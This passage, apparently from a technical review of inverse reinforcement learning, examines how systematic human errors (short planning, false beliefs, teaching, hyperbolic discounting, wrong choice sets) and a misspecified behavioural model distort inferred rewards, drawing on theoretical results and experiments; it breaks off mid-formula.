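β could absorb some of these errors but not others. In the four-in-a-row model, the player overlooks a fresh random set of patterns at each move, so an oversight on one move says nothing about the next, as with Boltzmann noise. A short search, by contrast, causes the same mistake whenever the same trap lies just beyond its reach. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted search, oversights and noise as separate quantities, and found that the model needed both search and oversights to predict people well. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* draws a similar distinction for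 ageing. Older adults planned about 0.3 steps less far ahead than younger ones, a difference that the study measured separately from how noisy their responses were. A low β can stand in for the noise, but a person who looks less far ahead may be perfectly consistent.

### Sensible actions on wrong beliefs

A person can also plan carefully and still go wrong because she is mistaken about what her actions do, like the commuter who avoids the river road because she thinks last year's roadworks are still there. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person with MCE, but replace the true transition probabilities with the ones she believes.

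They estimated the beliefs from tasks whose rewards they already knew. With only one task, any behaviour would fit the belief that every action leads straight to the goal, so they used several tasks with different rewards and required the beliefs to be the same in all of them.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. There were nine tasks, each with a different landing site. The players gave an average of 6.4 out of 7 to the statement that they understood how to complete the task, but only 1.2 to the statement that they hadn't crashed. Reddy and colleagues observed that they seemed to play as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the beliefs fitted to their play described a slower game than the real one.

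The researchers then built an assistant that used the fitted beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go next, and chose the action that would take the craft there under the real physics. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game had done what they intended rose from 2.8 to 5.3 out of 7.

This is good evidence that the errors followed a pattern, since an assistant could hardly have corrected pure noise this way. It is weaker evidence that false beliefs caused them, because someone who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would help a slow player whatever she believed. Reddy and colleagues themselves mention that people might know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard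 to think through.

Under any of these explanations, the model would fit badly even with a different β. Lowering β makes all errors more common but keeps the worst ones rarest. If crashing is worse than hovering for too long, Boltzmann rationality predicts that players will overuse the engine more often than they underuse it, but the players appeared to do the opposite.

### Showing someone how

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator is trying to do the task well. Someone who knows that an observer is learning from her may instead try to show clearly what she wants. People know this when an experiment asks them for demonstrations, but not usually when their locations are logged in the background.

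Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who thinks about what the observer will infer. The observer assumes that she is simply doing the task, with Boltzmann noise over Q*, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the reward. The teacher then chooses her demonstration ξ according to

P(ξ | R) ∝ P_observer(R | ξ)^κ,

where κ measures how strongly she favours the clearest demonstrations.

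Suppose two equally short routes lead to a goal, one across an orange tile and one across a white tile that everyone knows is worth 0. The observer thinks the orange tile is equally likely to be worth 0 (safe) or −2. With β = 1, a person who is just doing the task crosses the orange tile 50% of the time if it is safe and 12% of the time if it isn't. An observer who sees her cross it therefore thinks it is safe with probability 81%, and one who sees her take the white route thinks so with probability 36%. If the tile is safe, a teacher with κ = 1 chooses between the routes in proportion to those two probabilities, so she crosses the orange tile 69% of the time. That share approaches 100% as κ increases.

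In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online to move around a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other half earned a bonus based on how well a partner who didn't know the goal did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some paths made the destination clearer than others. People showing the task to a partner took the clearer path on 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing it.

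A second experiment, with another 60 people, used coloured tiles that were either safe or lost people points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and walked in loops over the boundary between two safe colours.

No value of β reproduces this. The Boltzmann rule gives two routes with equal rewards the same probability at any β. Lowering β makes detours more common, including detours over dangerous tiles, which the teachers avoided.

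This departure can help the observer even if he doesn't know about it. Ho and colleagues gave both kinds of demonstration to a standard IRL algorithm that assumes people are simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered rewards closer to the true ones when people were showing the task. The benefit may not carry over to every task. If someone loops over safe tiles worth 0 to emphasize that they are safe, an algorithm can wrongly infer that the tiles themselves are rewarding. That error matters little when the question is which tiles to avoid, but it could matter to an assistant that weighs walking on those tiles against something else she wants.

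### Demonstrators who are still learning

Both models also assume a fixed policy, but people improve with practice. In one experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play four-in-a-row in five sessions. The players' strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. In the fitted model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. The same trends appeared over the first 100 games of 1,000 people who played on their phones at home. So a method that combines a person's first games with her later ones fits a single policy to two rather different ways of playing.

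Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can learn from someone who is still working out what is best for her. One of the two kinds of learner they consider, a "no-regret" learner, may make any mistakes at first, but her average loss per step compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. If she is choosing among films, for instance, the observer can guess that the last film she chose is her favourite and choose it himself, so he copies her one step late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, his total loss is at most 1 more than hers, because he has to make his first guess before seeing her choose. When there are several states, he has to make one such guess in each.

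But he can't learn how much she likes the other films, just as he couldn't if she were a perfect optimiser. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can rule out a persistent error in the sizes of the inferred rewards.

Their other learner follows the Boltzmann rule at each step, using her current estimates of the rewards, which become more accurate over time. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and infers the rewards from those frequencies. His average error also shrinks towards zero if he knows β. In tasks with several states, he recovers action values in the states she visits often enough.

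Choices made while a person is still learning can distort the observer's estimate for a long time. Suppose a commuter with β = 0.49 per minute is new to the city and takes the motorway and the river road equally often for her first 20 mornings. After that, she knows that the motorway is six minutes better and takes it 95% of the time. The observer's estimate of the difference is about 3.7 minutes after 100 mornings and 5.7 after 1,000. Dropping the first 20 mornings would fix the problem, but the observer would have to know when she had finished learning.

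A rising β could describe a learner who errs less over time, but not one whose early errors are all in the same direction, such as a newcomer who has heard that the river road is slow. The guarantees also depend on her beliefs eventually becoming accurate. If she never tries the river road, she can't find out that the roadworks have ended, and neither theorem applies to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that exact Boltzmann choice requires perfect estimates of the values, which they wouldn't expect from people with limited abilities.

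### Do the errors cancel in a crowd?

A defender of the Boltzmann rule can accept all of this about individuals but argue that it matters less for groups. One driver may always take a slightly slow route past the station, and another a slightly slow route past the park. Each driver is predictable, but if their habits are unrelated, the errors in a log of thousands of drivers may look much like independent noise around the best route, which may be enough for predicting traffic.

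The defence requires many people, not just many observations. Suppose 27% of drivers habitually take the slower of two routes, and an observer records 100 mornings from each of ten drivers. If all 1,000 choices were independent, the observer's estimate of that share would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But if each driver always takes the same route, there are effectively only ten observations, and the standard error is 14 points. A method that assumes independent errors would therefore give a standard error about ten times too small.

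It also requires the drivers to want the same things. If some take the slower route out of habit and others because they enjoy it, even data from a large number of drivers won't show which reason applies to any one of them.

Most importantly, errors have to differ from person to person to be independent noise, and the evidence suggests that many don't. The Lunar Lander players tended to err in the same direction. Reddy and colleagues also cite a classic experiment in which people tended to neglect inertia when judging how objects move, and their judgements were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. Almost everyone who looks five moves ahead will fall into a trap that is ten moves deep. In Overcooked, the model that Laidlaw and Dragan trained on some people's games predicted other people's play well. Part of that success must come from correct play or from players standing still,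 but we would also expect it if players shared some of their mistakes.

Averaging does not reduce a shared error. If every driver relies on a map that wrongly shows the river road as closed, recording more drivers misleads an observer just as recording more of one driver's trips would.

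## Which departures from the models leave the inferred reward intact, in theory?

People plan only a few moves ahead, act on false beliefs and repeat their mistakes, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality or the MCE model will always be somewhat wrong about how they choose. He can still infer their preferences correctly despite some of these errors. If he assumes that the commuter takes her better route on 95% of mornings but she takes it on 90%, he still gets her preference right. In 2023 Skalse and Abate worked out which errors leave the inferred preferences correct.

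### Two standards for a sound inference

Their framework uses two behavioural models. The first, g, is the rule that the demonstrator really follows, and the second, f, is the rule that the observer assumes. If her true reward is R*, an observer with unlimited data learns her policy g(R*) exactly. He then looks for a reward R_H that would lead to the same policy under his own assumption:

f(R_H) = g(R*).

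The weak standard requires R_H and R* to have the same best policies, and the strong standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order. An assistant that can follow any policy needs only the weak standard, while one that must choose between imperfect plans needs the strong one. Skalse and Abate also require that the observer's model meet the standard when the model is correct, and that it be able to produce any policy the demonstrator might follow.

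Most of their results come from one lemma. Two rewards are equivalent if they meet the chosen standard. The lemma is that f tolerates g exactly when the demonstrator always behaves as f would predict for some reward equivalent to her own. One can therefore find the harmless errors by listing the equivalent rewards and seeing what behaviour f predicts for each.

| Observer's model | Errors tolerated under the weak standard | Errors tolerated under the strong standard |
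|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann over Q* | Any demonstrator whose likeliest actions in each state are the optimal ones | Only a wrong β |
| MCE | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | Only a wrong α |
| Optimality | None | None |

### Why the likeliest action is enough

The weak result for Boltzmann rationality covers any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally. The observer can always fit such a policy π by setting

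Q_H(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s),

because some reward produces any table of Q values:

R_H(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_b Q_H(s′, b).

A logarithm preserves order, so the observer assigns the highest value in each state to the action the person is most likely to take. If that action is optimal under the person's true reward in every state, the inferred and true rewards have the same best policies. If it is suboptimal in even one state, the observer will infer that it is optimal there, and the best policies will differ.

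A demonstrator who simply takes the best action 95% of the time therefore meets the condition, as does a commuter who makes more mistakes at confusing interchanges than at simple forks. A walker who takes the second-best route every day does not meet it, nor does a player who walks into the same trap whenever it lies beyond her planning depth. An MCE demonstrator can also fail to meet it. If the diner goes to restaurant B on 86% of evenings because its menu is longer, a Boltzmann observer will conclude that she prefers the food there.

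This guarantee is limited, because if a person's most likely action is optimal in every state, an assistant can find an optimal policy without inferring any reward, by always doing what the person does most often. An inferred reward is useful mainly in new environments, where the sizes of the inferred values matter as well as their order.

The sizes can also matter in the old environment. Suppose the commuter follows the 95% rule, and the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 0.49 per minute. The observer correctly infers that the motorway is six minutes better than the river road, but also infers that queueing at a jammed interchange is six minutes worse than taking the side streets, when it is actually ten minutes worse. An assistant then uses the inferred reward to choose between two plans. The first takes the river road on a quarter of mornings, which adds an average of 1.5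 minutes. The second always takes the motorway and queues in every jam. Jams occur on 20% of mornings, so this adds an average of 2 minutes. The inferred reward puts the second plan's delay at only 1.2 minutes, so the assistant picks the second plan even though it is worse.

### Why the strong standard tolerates so little

Two rewards that rank all policies alike can differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and scale. Of these, only scale affects a Boltzmann or MCE policy, and changing it is equivalent to changing β or α. By the lemma, these models are therefore robust, under the strong standard, only to demonstrators with a different β or α. That parameter may depend on the person's reward, so people with more at stake can be more careful overall, but it must be the same in every state.

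In their longer article, Skalse and Abate argue that other behavioural models will probably have a similar harmless parameter. If a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward, they must also depend on the reward's scale for the model to be useful. Otherwise, shrinking any reward towards zero would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the model would predict the same behaviour for every reward as for a reward of zero.

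The MCE model can fail even the weak standard when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. Suppose the single dish at restaurant A is worth 1 to a diner, and each of the ten dishes at B is worth 1.5. With β = 1, she goes to B on 62% of evenings. An MCE observer who knows the value of A's dish and assumes α = 1 expects the longer menu to attract her, so he infers from the 62% that each dish at B is worth only −0.80 to her. He concludes that A's dish is better than any at B, although she prefers B's dishes and goes there more often.

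The optimality model fails the strong standard even when it is correct, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how suboptimal policies compare. It can meet the weak standard if the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action and never takes a suboptimal one. But the observer then treats every action he sees as optimal, so any departure from this pattern changes his conclusion.

### A wrong discount factor or a wrong map

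The observer must also assume a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities. None of the three models is robust to an error in either, even under the weak standard.

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a prize in ten steps. The prize is worth 1/0.9¹⁰, or 2.87, to her. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that it is worth 1/0.99¹⁰, or 1.11. If an assistant using this estimate can later give her either the prize or a reward of 2 immediately, it will choose the reward of 2, leaving her 0.87 worse off.

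The error doesn't affect planning while the prize is ten steps away. An assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 values the delayed prize at 1, which is what it is worth to her. More generally, if a Boltzmann observer uses the same wrong discount factor to infer the reward and to plan, the two errors cancel in the original environment, and he finds the policies that are best for her. This is still a failure under the theorem because it compares the two rewards under a single discount factor. So the result matters most to someone who later corrects the discount factor or uses the reward where the delays are different.

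Errors in the transition probabilities can cancel in the same way. Similarly, Google's reward for passing the gate in Nottingham gave good routes as long as the error in the map was not corrected.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a slippery grid to illustrate the effect of assuming the wrong transition probabilities. A person who tries to move right ends up to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One reward that fits the paper's description gives 3 for a straight move right, −3 for a straight move left and 0 for everything else. Another gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards make an attempt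 to move right worth 1 on average, an attempt to move left worth −1, and an attempt to move up or down worth 0. If the grid isn't slippery, going right earns more under the first reward and going left earns more under the second. An observer who doesn't know that the demonstrator's grid was slippery can therefore infer the opposite of the demonstrator's actual preference.

The commuter who avoids the river road because of last year's roadworks is a related case. She plans with different transition probabilities from those the observer assumes.

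Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. It is also hard to measure, and published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely. In 2023 they still expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct policies. Their first two standards couldn't test that expectation, because under them two rewards are either equivalent or not.

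### How far apart are two rewards?

To tell small errors from large ones, Skalse and Abate measured the distance between rewards with STARC, which is computed in three steps. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers doesn't reflect how rewards rank policies. A reward and its double can be far apart by that measure, even though they rank all policies the same way. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

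1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping or redistribution, take the smallest, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared values.
2. Divide it by its size, so that scale no longer matters. (A reward of zero stays zero.)
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses among three options worth 2, 1 and 0. The first step subtracts the average, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. If an observer infers 1, 2 and 0 instead, swapping the top two options, the distance is 0.5. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.5, although the observer still gets the best option right. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as "nearly orthogonal", or almost unrelated, but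 under their formula unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart.

The distance also limits the loss in true reward when someone replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward ranks at least as high. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most a constant times the distance. The worst possible loss is also at least another constant times the distance, so if the distance is large, some such replacement would lose a lot of true reward. EPIC, the measure that Baur and colleagues used, lacks these guarantees. Two rewards that differ only by redistribution can have an EPIC distance close to 1.

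With this distance, the lemma becomes a matter of degree. Boltzmann rationality and the MCE model keep the error below a threshold ε exactly when the demonstrator always behaves as the model would predict for some reward within ε of her own. Apart from changes that never affect the ranking, that other reward can differ from hers by about 2ε times the size of her standardised reward, according to the longer article by Skalse and Abate. (The conference paper allows only half as much, because its proof leaves out the halving in the third step.)

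### Small departures and large errors

Skalse and Abate prove that no wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, guarantees an error below 0.5 on the new measure. The only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next.

Their explanation relies on potential shaping, which no longer cancels when the discount factor changes, as in the example of the park and the cinema. If the shaping is large enough, even a tiny change in the factor can change the best plan. Suppose we add 900 to a person's reward for entering a café on her way home and subtract 1,000 from her reward for leaving it. These cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.91 they make the stop worse by 10.

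Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when the true one is 0.9. Two people whose rewards differ only by shaping at 0.9 behave identically, so he draws the same conclusion about both. But at 0.91 their rewards can be as much as 1 apart, in which case his conclusion is at least 0.5 away from one of them. Comparing rewards at 0.9 instead doesn't help. The two people's rewards are then equivalent, but he still has to choose among many rewards that fit the behavior equally well at 0.91 and disagree at 0.9. The proof for transition probabilities is similar, with redistribution in place of shaping.

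These examples need enormous rewards that almost cancel. If neither change at the café could exceed 10, the stop would get worse by at most 0.1. In the prize example, an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.91 would make only a small error, inferring a value of 2.57 instead of 2.87. The theorem shows that a close guess at the discount factor doesn't by itself guarantee a small error, but it doesn't show that close guesses usually lead to large ones.

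Skalse and Abate consider a demonstrator whose policy always stays within a small distance δ of the one the observer's model predicts. They show that the inferred reward is then guaranteed to be close to the true one only if the model always assigns clearly different policies to very different rewards. No smooth model does this, so neither Boltzmann rationality nor the MCE model offers this guarantee.

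The simplest reason is that people who barely care act almost at random. With β = 0.49 per minute, a commuter who prefers the motorway by a hundredth of a minute takes it on 50.1% of mornings, and one who prefers the river road by as much takes the motorway on 49.9%. The distance between their rewards is 1 because their preferences are opposite, but a tiny error in the observed behaviour is enough to mistake one commuter for the other. That mistake would leave either commuter barely worse off, and Skalse and Abate agree that this case isn't very worrying by itself. But they point out that requiring the reward as a whole to be large doesn't solve the problem. Shaping can make the reward large for someone who loves entering the café and hates leaving it, even though she barely cares whether she stops there.

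The problem does go away if the observer instead knows that the part of the reward that affects choices is neither tiny nor huge. For both models, behaviour determines this part and varies smoothly with it, so within those bounds a small enough error in the observed behaviour can cause only a small error in the inferred reward. For example, a commuter who prefers the motorway by one minute takes it on 62% of mornings. An observer who records 61% infers a preference of 0.9 minutes.

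### People who change their minds

All these results assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* controls how steeply they discount. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended Boltzmann rationality to cover people who discount this way.

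Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym, with *k* = 1. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting rules out reversals like this.

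The optimal choice is then no longer obvious. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive person joins because she expects to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she never joins. If we add Boltzmann noise with β = 1, the naive person joins 73% of the time and, once she joins, exercises 27% of the time. The sophisticated person joins 27% of the time.

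An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread the naive person. He sees that members usually go home, so he assumes that she expects to do the same. If he takes going home to be worth 0, he can explain why she usually joins only by inferring that buying a membership is worth 1 to her, when it is actually worth −1.

Skalse and Abate left errors about the discount function to later work. Their theorems concern an observer who knows exactly how the person discounts. Even then, the person's behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine what would be best under a different form of discounting. In the gym example, suppose the true rewards were instead 14 for joining, −46 for exercising and −30 for going home after joining, with the benefits still worth 30. The naive and sophisticated people would behave as before. But with exponential discounting at 0.9, the best plan is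 to join and exercise under the original rewards, and not to join under the new ones.

That matters to an adviser who wants to help her follow a consistent plan, since a plan is consistent in every situation only under exponential discounting. The result also covers someone who gives full weight to the next few steps and none to anything later, which is one way to describe a short planning horizon. It applies only to tasks that are certain to end within a fixed number of steps. According to the abstract, IRL can't generally identify "the correct optimal policy" for such people, but the proof concerns policies for a discount function other than their own.

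### Finite logs and likely rewards

With a finite log, even a correct model can fail the weak standard. A commuter with β = 0.1 queues in 27% of jams. If the log contains only five jams, there is a 13% chance that she queued in most of them. An observer with no prior beliefs and no restrictions on the reward would then conclude that she prefers queueing. The theorems don't cover how quickly this risk falls as the log grows.

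Skalse and Abate show that their guarantees still hold when the possible rewards are restricted, but some of the negative results may not. For example, they argue that in a task where only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor has no effect on which policies are best, so using a wrong discount factor may be harmless.

That is true when each action has only one possible outcome, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a person can choose between a 50% chance of a prize now and the same prize for certain in ten steps. If her discount factor is 0.9 and she values the prize at 10, the gamble is worth 5 and the certain prize 3.5, so she usually gambles. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 thinks the delayed prize is worth 90% as much to her as an immediate one. He can explain her preference for the gamble only by inferring that she wants to avoid the prize.

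Under the theorems, a model is also unsafe if it fails for a single possible reward, however strange. Skalse and Abate suggest a less strict test. Suppose the true reward lies in some set of likely rewards with 95% probability, and the observer picks a reward from that set whenever one fits. If the model is safe for every reward in the set, the inference is sound with at least 95% probability. A prior that gives a very low probability to a reward of 900 for entering a café would rule out the example with 0.9 and 0.91. It wouldn't help the observer who assumed 0.99 and valued the prize at 1.11 instead of 2.87, because both values are plausible.

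## How much harm does a wrong model do in experiments?

Experiments can measure how far the errors that the theorems show could mislead an observer do so in ordinary tasks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated every demonstrator, so they knew the true rewards. They altered value iteration, the step-by-step calculation behind Q*, one part at a time to produce eight kinds of error. Some demonstrators chose with Boltzmann noise. Others overrated their control over chance, were too optimistic or pessimistic, or had a distorted sense of gains and losses. One kind cared about the best moment of a trajectory instead of the total reward, and the remaining three were short-sighted in different ways.

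### When an error helps the observer

In the first tests, Chan and colleagues gave the observer the exact type and strength of the demonstrator's error. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards, and showed the observer 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored its inferences by log loss, the negative log of the final probability it gave to the true reward. With 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of error led to better inferences than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was the distorted sense of gains and losses. The comparison used the most helpful strength of each error, so it doesn't show that people's actual errors improve inference.

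For example, suppose a five-by-five grid has some holes and two rewards, and the farther reward is worth 4. A rational person walks around a hole to reach it whether the nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing, so her path doesn't reveal which. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth nothing. An observer who knows her planning horizon can therefore infer the nearer reward's value from her path.

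Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into another lane and the observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Before he saw any driving, the observer's log loss was log 4, or 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and his log loss stayed at 1.38. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and his log loss fell to 0.69, as if he had ruled out two of the four weights. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly. Such demonstrations would be poor to copy, and they help only an observer who has a precise model of the error.

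### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality

In the next tests, the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality whatever the demonstrator's error was. This harmed inference far more than the errors had when the observer knew about them. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the demonstration and keep the prior. With 64 equally likely rewards, an observer who keeps the prior has a log loss of 4.2, while one who becomes convinced of a wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9.

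The grid again shows why. A person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away for her to consider. A Boltzmann-rational person would take this path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. If the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one 1, an observer who assumes she is Boltzmann-rational therefore greatly underestimates the top reward relative to the bottom one. If he had known that she plans at most four steps ahead, he would have concluded only that the bottom reward was worth something to her.

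An inexact model of the demonstrator's error could still be useful to the observer. In many cases, a model with the right kind of error but the wrong strength did much better than Boltzmann rationality. A model that correctly treated the demonstrator as short-sighted also did better, even if it assumed heavy discounting when the real cause was a short planning horizon, or the reverse.

### Guessing β too high or too low

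Chan and colleagues' observer used a fixed β (10 in the random MDPs). In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked how much the observer could gain by estimating β instead. In a calibration phase, the researchers tell the person which reward to pursue, record her behaviour, and choose the β that makes that behaviour most probable. The observer then uses this β to infer a reward that he doesn't know.

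The simulated demonstrators walked through ten-by-ten grids with tiles of four colours, and the reward depended on the colours. The score was regret, which is 0 if a plan based on the inferred reward earns as much as the best plan and 1 if it earns no more than random movement. When the demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, 20 calibration demonstrations were enough for the observer to do about as well as if he had known β. With a default of β = 1, he did much worse when the demonstrators were very noisy, but the default did little harm when they were less noisy than it implied.

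To see where this asymmetry comes from, suppose a commuter cares only about time, which makes the motorway six minutes better than the river road, and her true β is 0.1 per minute. The observer considers both this reward and a wrong one that also counts the view, which makes the river road four minutes better. Over four mornings, she takes each road twice, which has a 31% chance of happening. With the correct β, these choices are only 1.1 times as likely under the wrong reward as under the true one. With β = 1, they are 51 times as likely under the wrong reward, because two six-minute mistakes are then much less likely than two four-minute ones.

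With β = 0.01, the observer concludes almost nothing from the same log. If she takes the motorway all four times, he favours the right reward by only 1.2 to 1, but further mornings will strengthen that conclusion. Guessing β too low therefore slows the observer's learning, whereas guessing too high makes him mistake slips for preferences. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the person's true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They recommend guessing low when in doubt.

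That advice is safer for choosing a plan than for measuring preferences. If the person is optimal, her true reward is not always a maximum-likelihood estimate, although Ghosal and colleagues claim that it is, whatever β the observer assumes. Suppose she takes the motorway every morning. Those choices are more probable if the motorway is ten minutes better than if it is one minute better. The motorway is the better route under both rewards, so the regret is zero, but an assistant that believed the difference was ten minutes when it was really one would give up too much of something else to avoid the river road. In the simulations, underestimating β increased the error in the inferred rewards, even though it hardly affected regret.

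### What a fitted β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues then gave the demonstrators systematic errors on top of Boltzmann noise with β = 1. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrators who discounted too heavily and for those who focused on the most intense moment. When demonstrators had both errors, the average regret was 0.37 with the default β and 0.11 with a fitted one. An observer who knew the exact errors had a regret of 0.05.

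A lower β can stand in for heavy discounting because both weaken a person's response to differences in reward. Suppose someone with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 is choosing between prizes worth 8 and 0, both three steps away. She acts as if the difference were 8 × 0.5³ = 1, so she takes the better prize 73% of the time. An observer who assumes she doesn't discount predicts the same rate by setting β to 1/8.

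But if she can have 1 now or 3 in two steps, she values the later prize at only 0.75 and takes the smaller one 56% of the time. No positive β predicts this. The observer does best by setting β to zero, but then he learns nothing, though he also avoids drawing a false conclusion.

Fitting β didn't help with optimistic or pessimistic demonstrators, who expected good or bad outcomes to be more likely than they were. The best β depended on the reward, so a value fitted during calibration didn't carry over. For the most extreme demonstrators, no combination of β and reward matched their behaviour well. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann rule did match the behaviour well, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the observer couldn't tell which reward was right.

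Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers then fitted β on four rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not clearly from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because it could also use the fitted β to identify the more reliable kind.

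These p-values assume that the 35 trials were independent, although each person contributed five. The researchers also deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by advancing the grid six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the person did nothing. Mistakes made under time pressure are probably closer to random noise than mistakes caused by a false belief or a habit, so this was a favourable test for a noise model.

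### Options the person never had

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person considered, as with the taxi passenger who never thought of borrowing a bicycle. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a similar example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper pack will conclude that she likes the packaging.

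They simulated such mistakes in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, where the demonstrator lost reward for time and for crossing lava, and gained 2 for reaching the goal. She always chose the best path in her own set of paths. The observer interpreted her choice with the Boltzmann rule but assumed a different set, which always included the path she chose. Regret is the reward he lost compared with an observer who knew her real options, so a negative figure means the mistake helped. The "best path" in the table is the best one in either set.

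| Observer's mistake | Was the best path open to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The mistakes were harmless on average when the best path was open to her. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if she would choose the same path from either set, and if each set is as likely to be hers as the observer's. Each case in which the wrong set hurts him then has an equally likely counterpart, with the two sets swapped, in which the mistake helps him by the same amount. This symmetry is why the first two figures in the table mirror each other. The average need not be zero for an observer who always errs in the same direction.

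The results were worst when her choice was the worst path in the observer's set. Suppose she has only two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the observer's set leaves out the other bad path and includes shorter ones with less lava, he will conclude that she likes lava and long walks. Such results were rare. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the 2.059 average. With only 24 cases of each kind, neither of the two higher averages is clearly different from zero.

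Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a set that contains all of the demonstrator's options will also contain the ones she rejected as worse. This avoids the complete reversal but not the mistake about the peanuts, which the robot made by assuming an extra option. A similar problem arose in another simulation, where the demonstrator considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the observer also included one that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. The observer's regret was 0.67, a third of the goal's value.

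### Do small modelling errors have to cause large reward errors?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the behavioural model. They measured the behavioural model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(true probability / predicted probability) over the actions the person takes.

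The first result is that a tiny divergence can go with a very large reward error. In the example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and her reward favours points near 0. She follows the Boltzmann rule except in a sliver of the line next to 1, where she is a billion times more likely to pick each point than the rule predicts. If the sliver covers a trillionth of the line, she still lands in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the rule describes her well. But if the observer sees only one choice and it falls in the sliver, the observer will infer that she favours points near 1.

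The proof does the same for any log of continuous actions, using a hypothetical demonstrator who is drawn to exactly the recorded actions. Those actions are her most likely ones only in the sense that no other point has a higher probability density. She would hardly ever produce such a log, and Hong and colleagues think the construction is unlikely to matter in practice.

Their second result is a bound for better-behaved models. Write θ* for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Then the expected squared error satisfies

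E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL,

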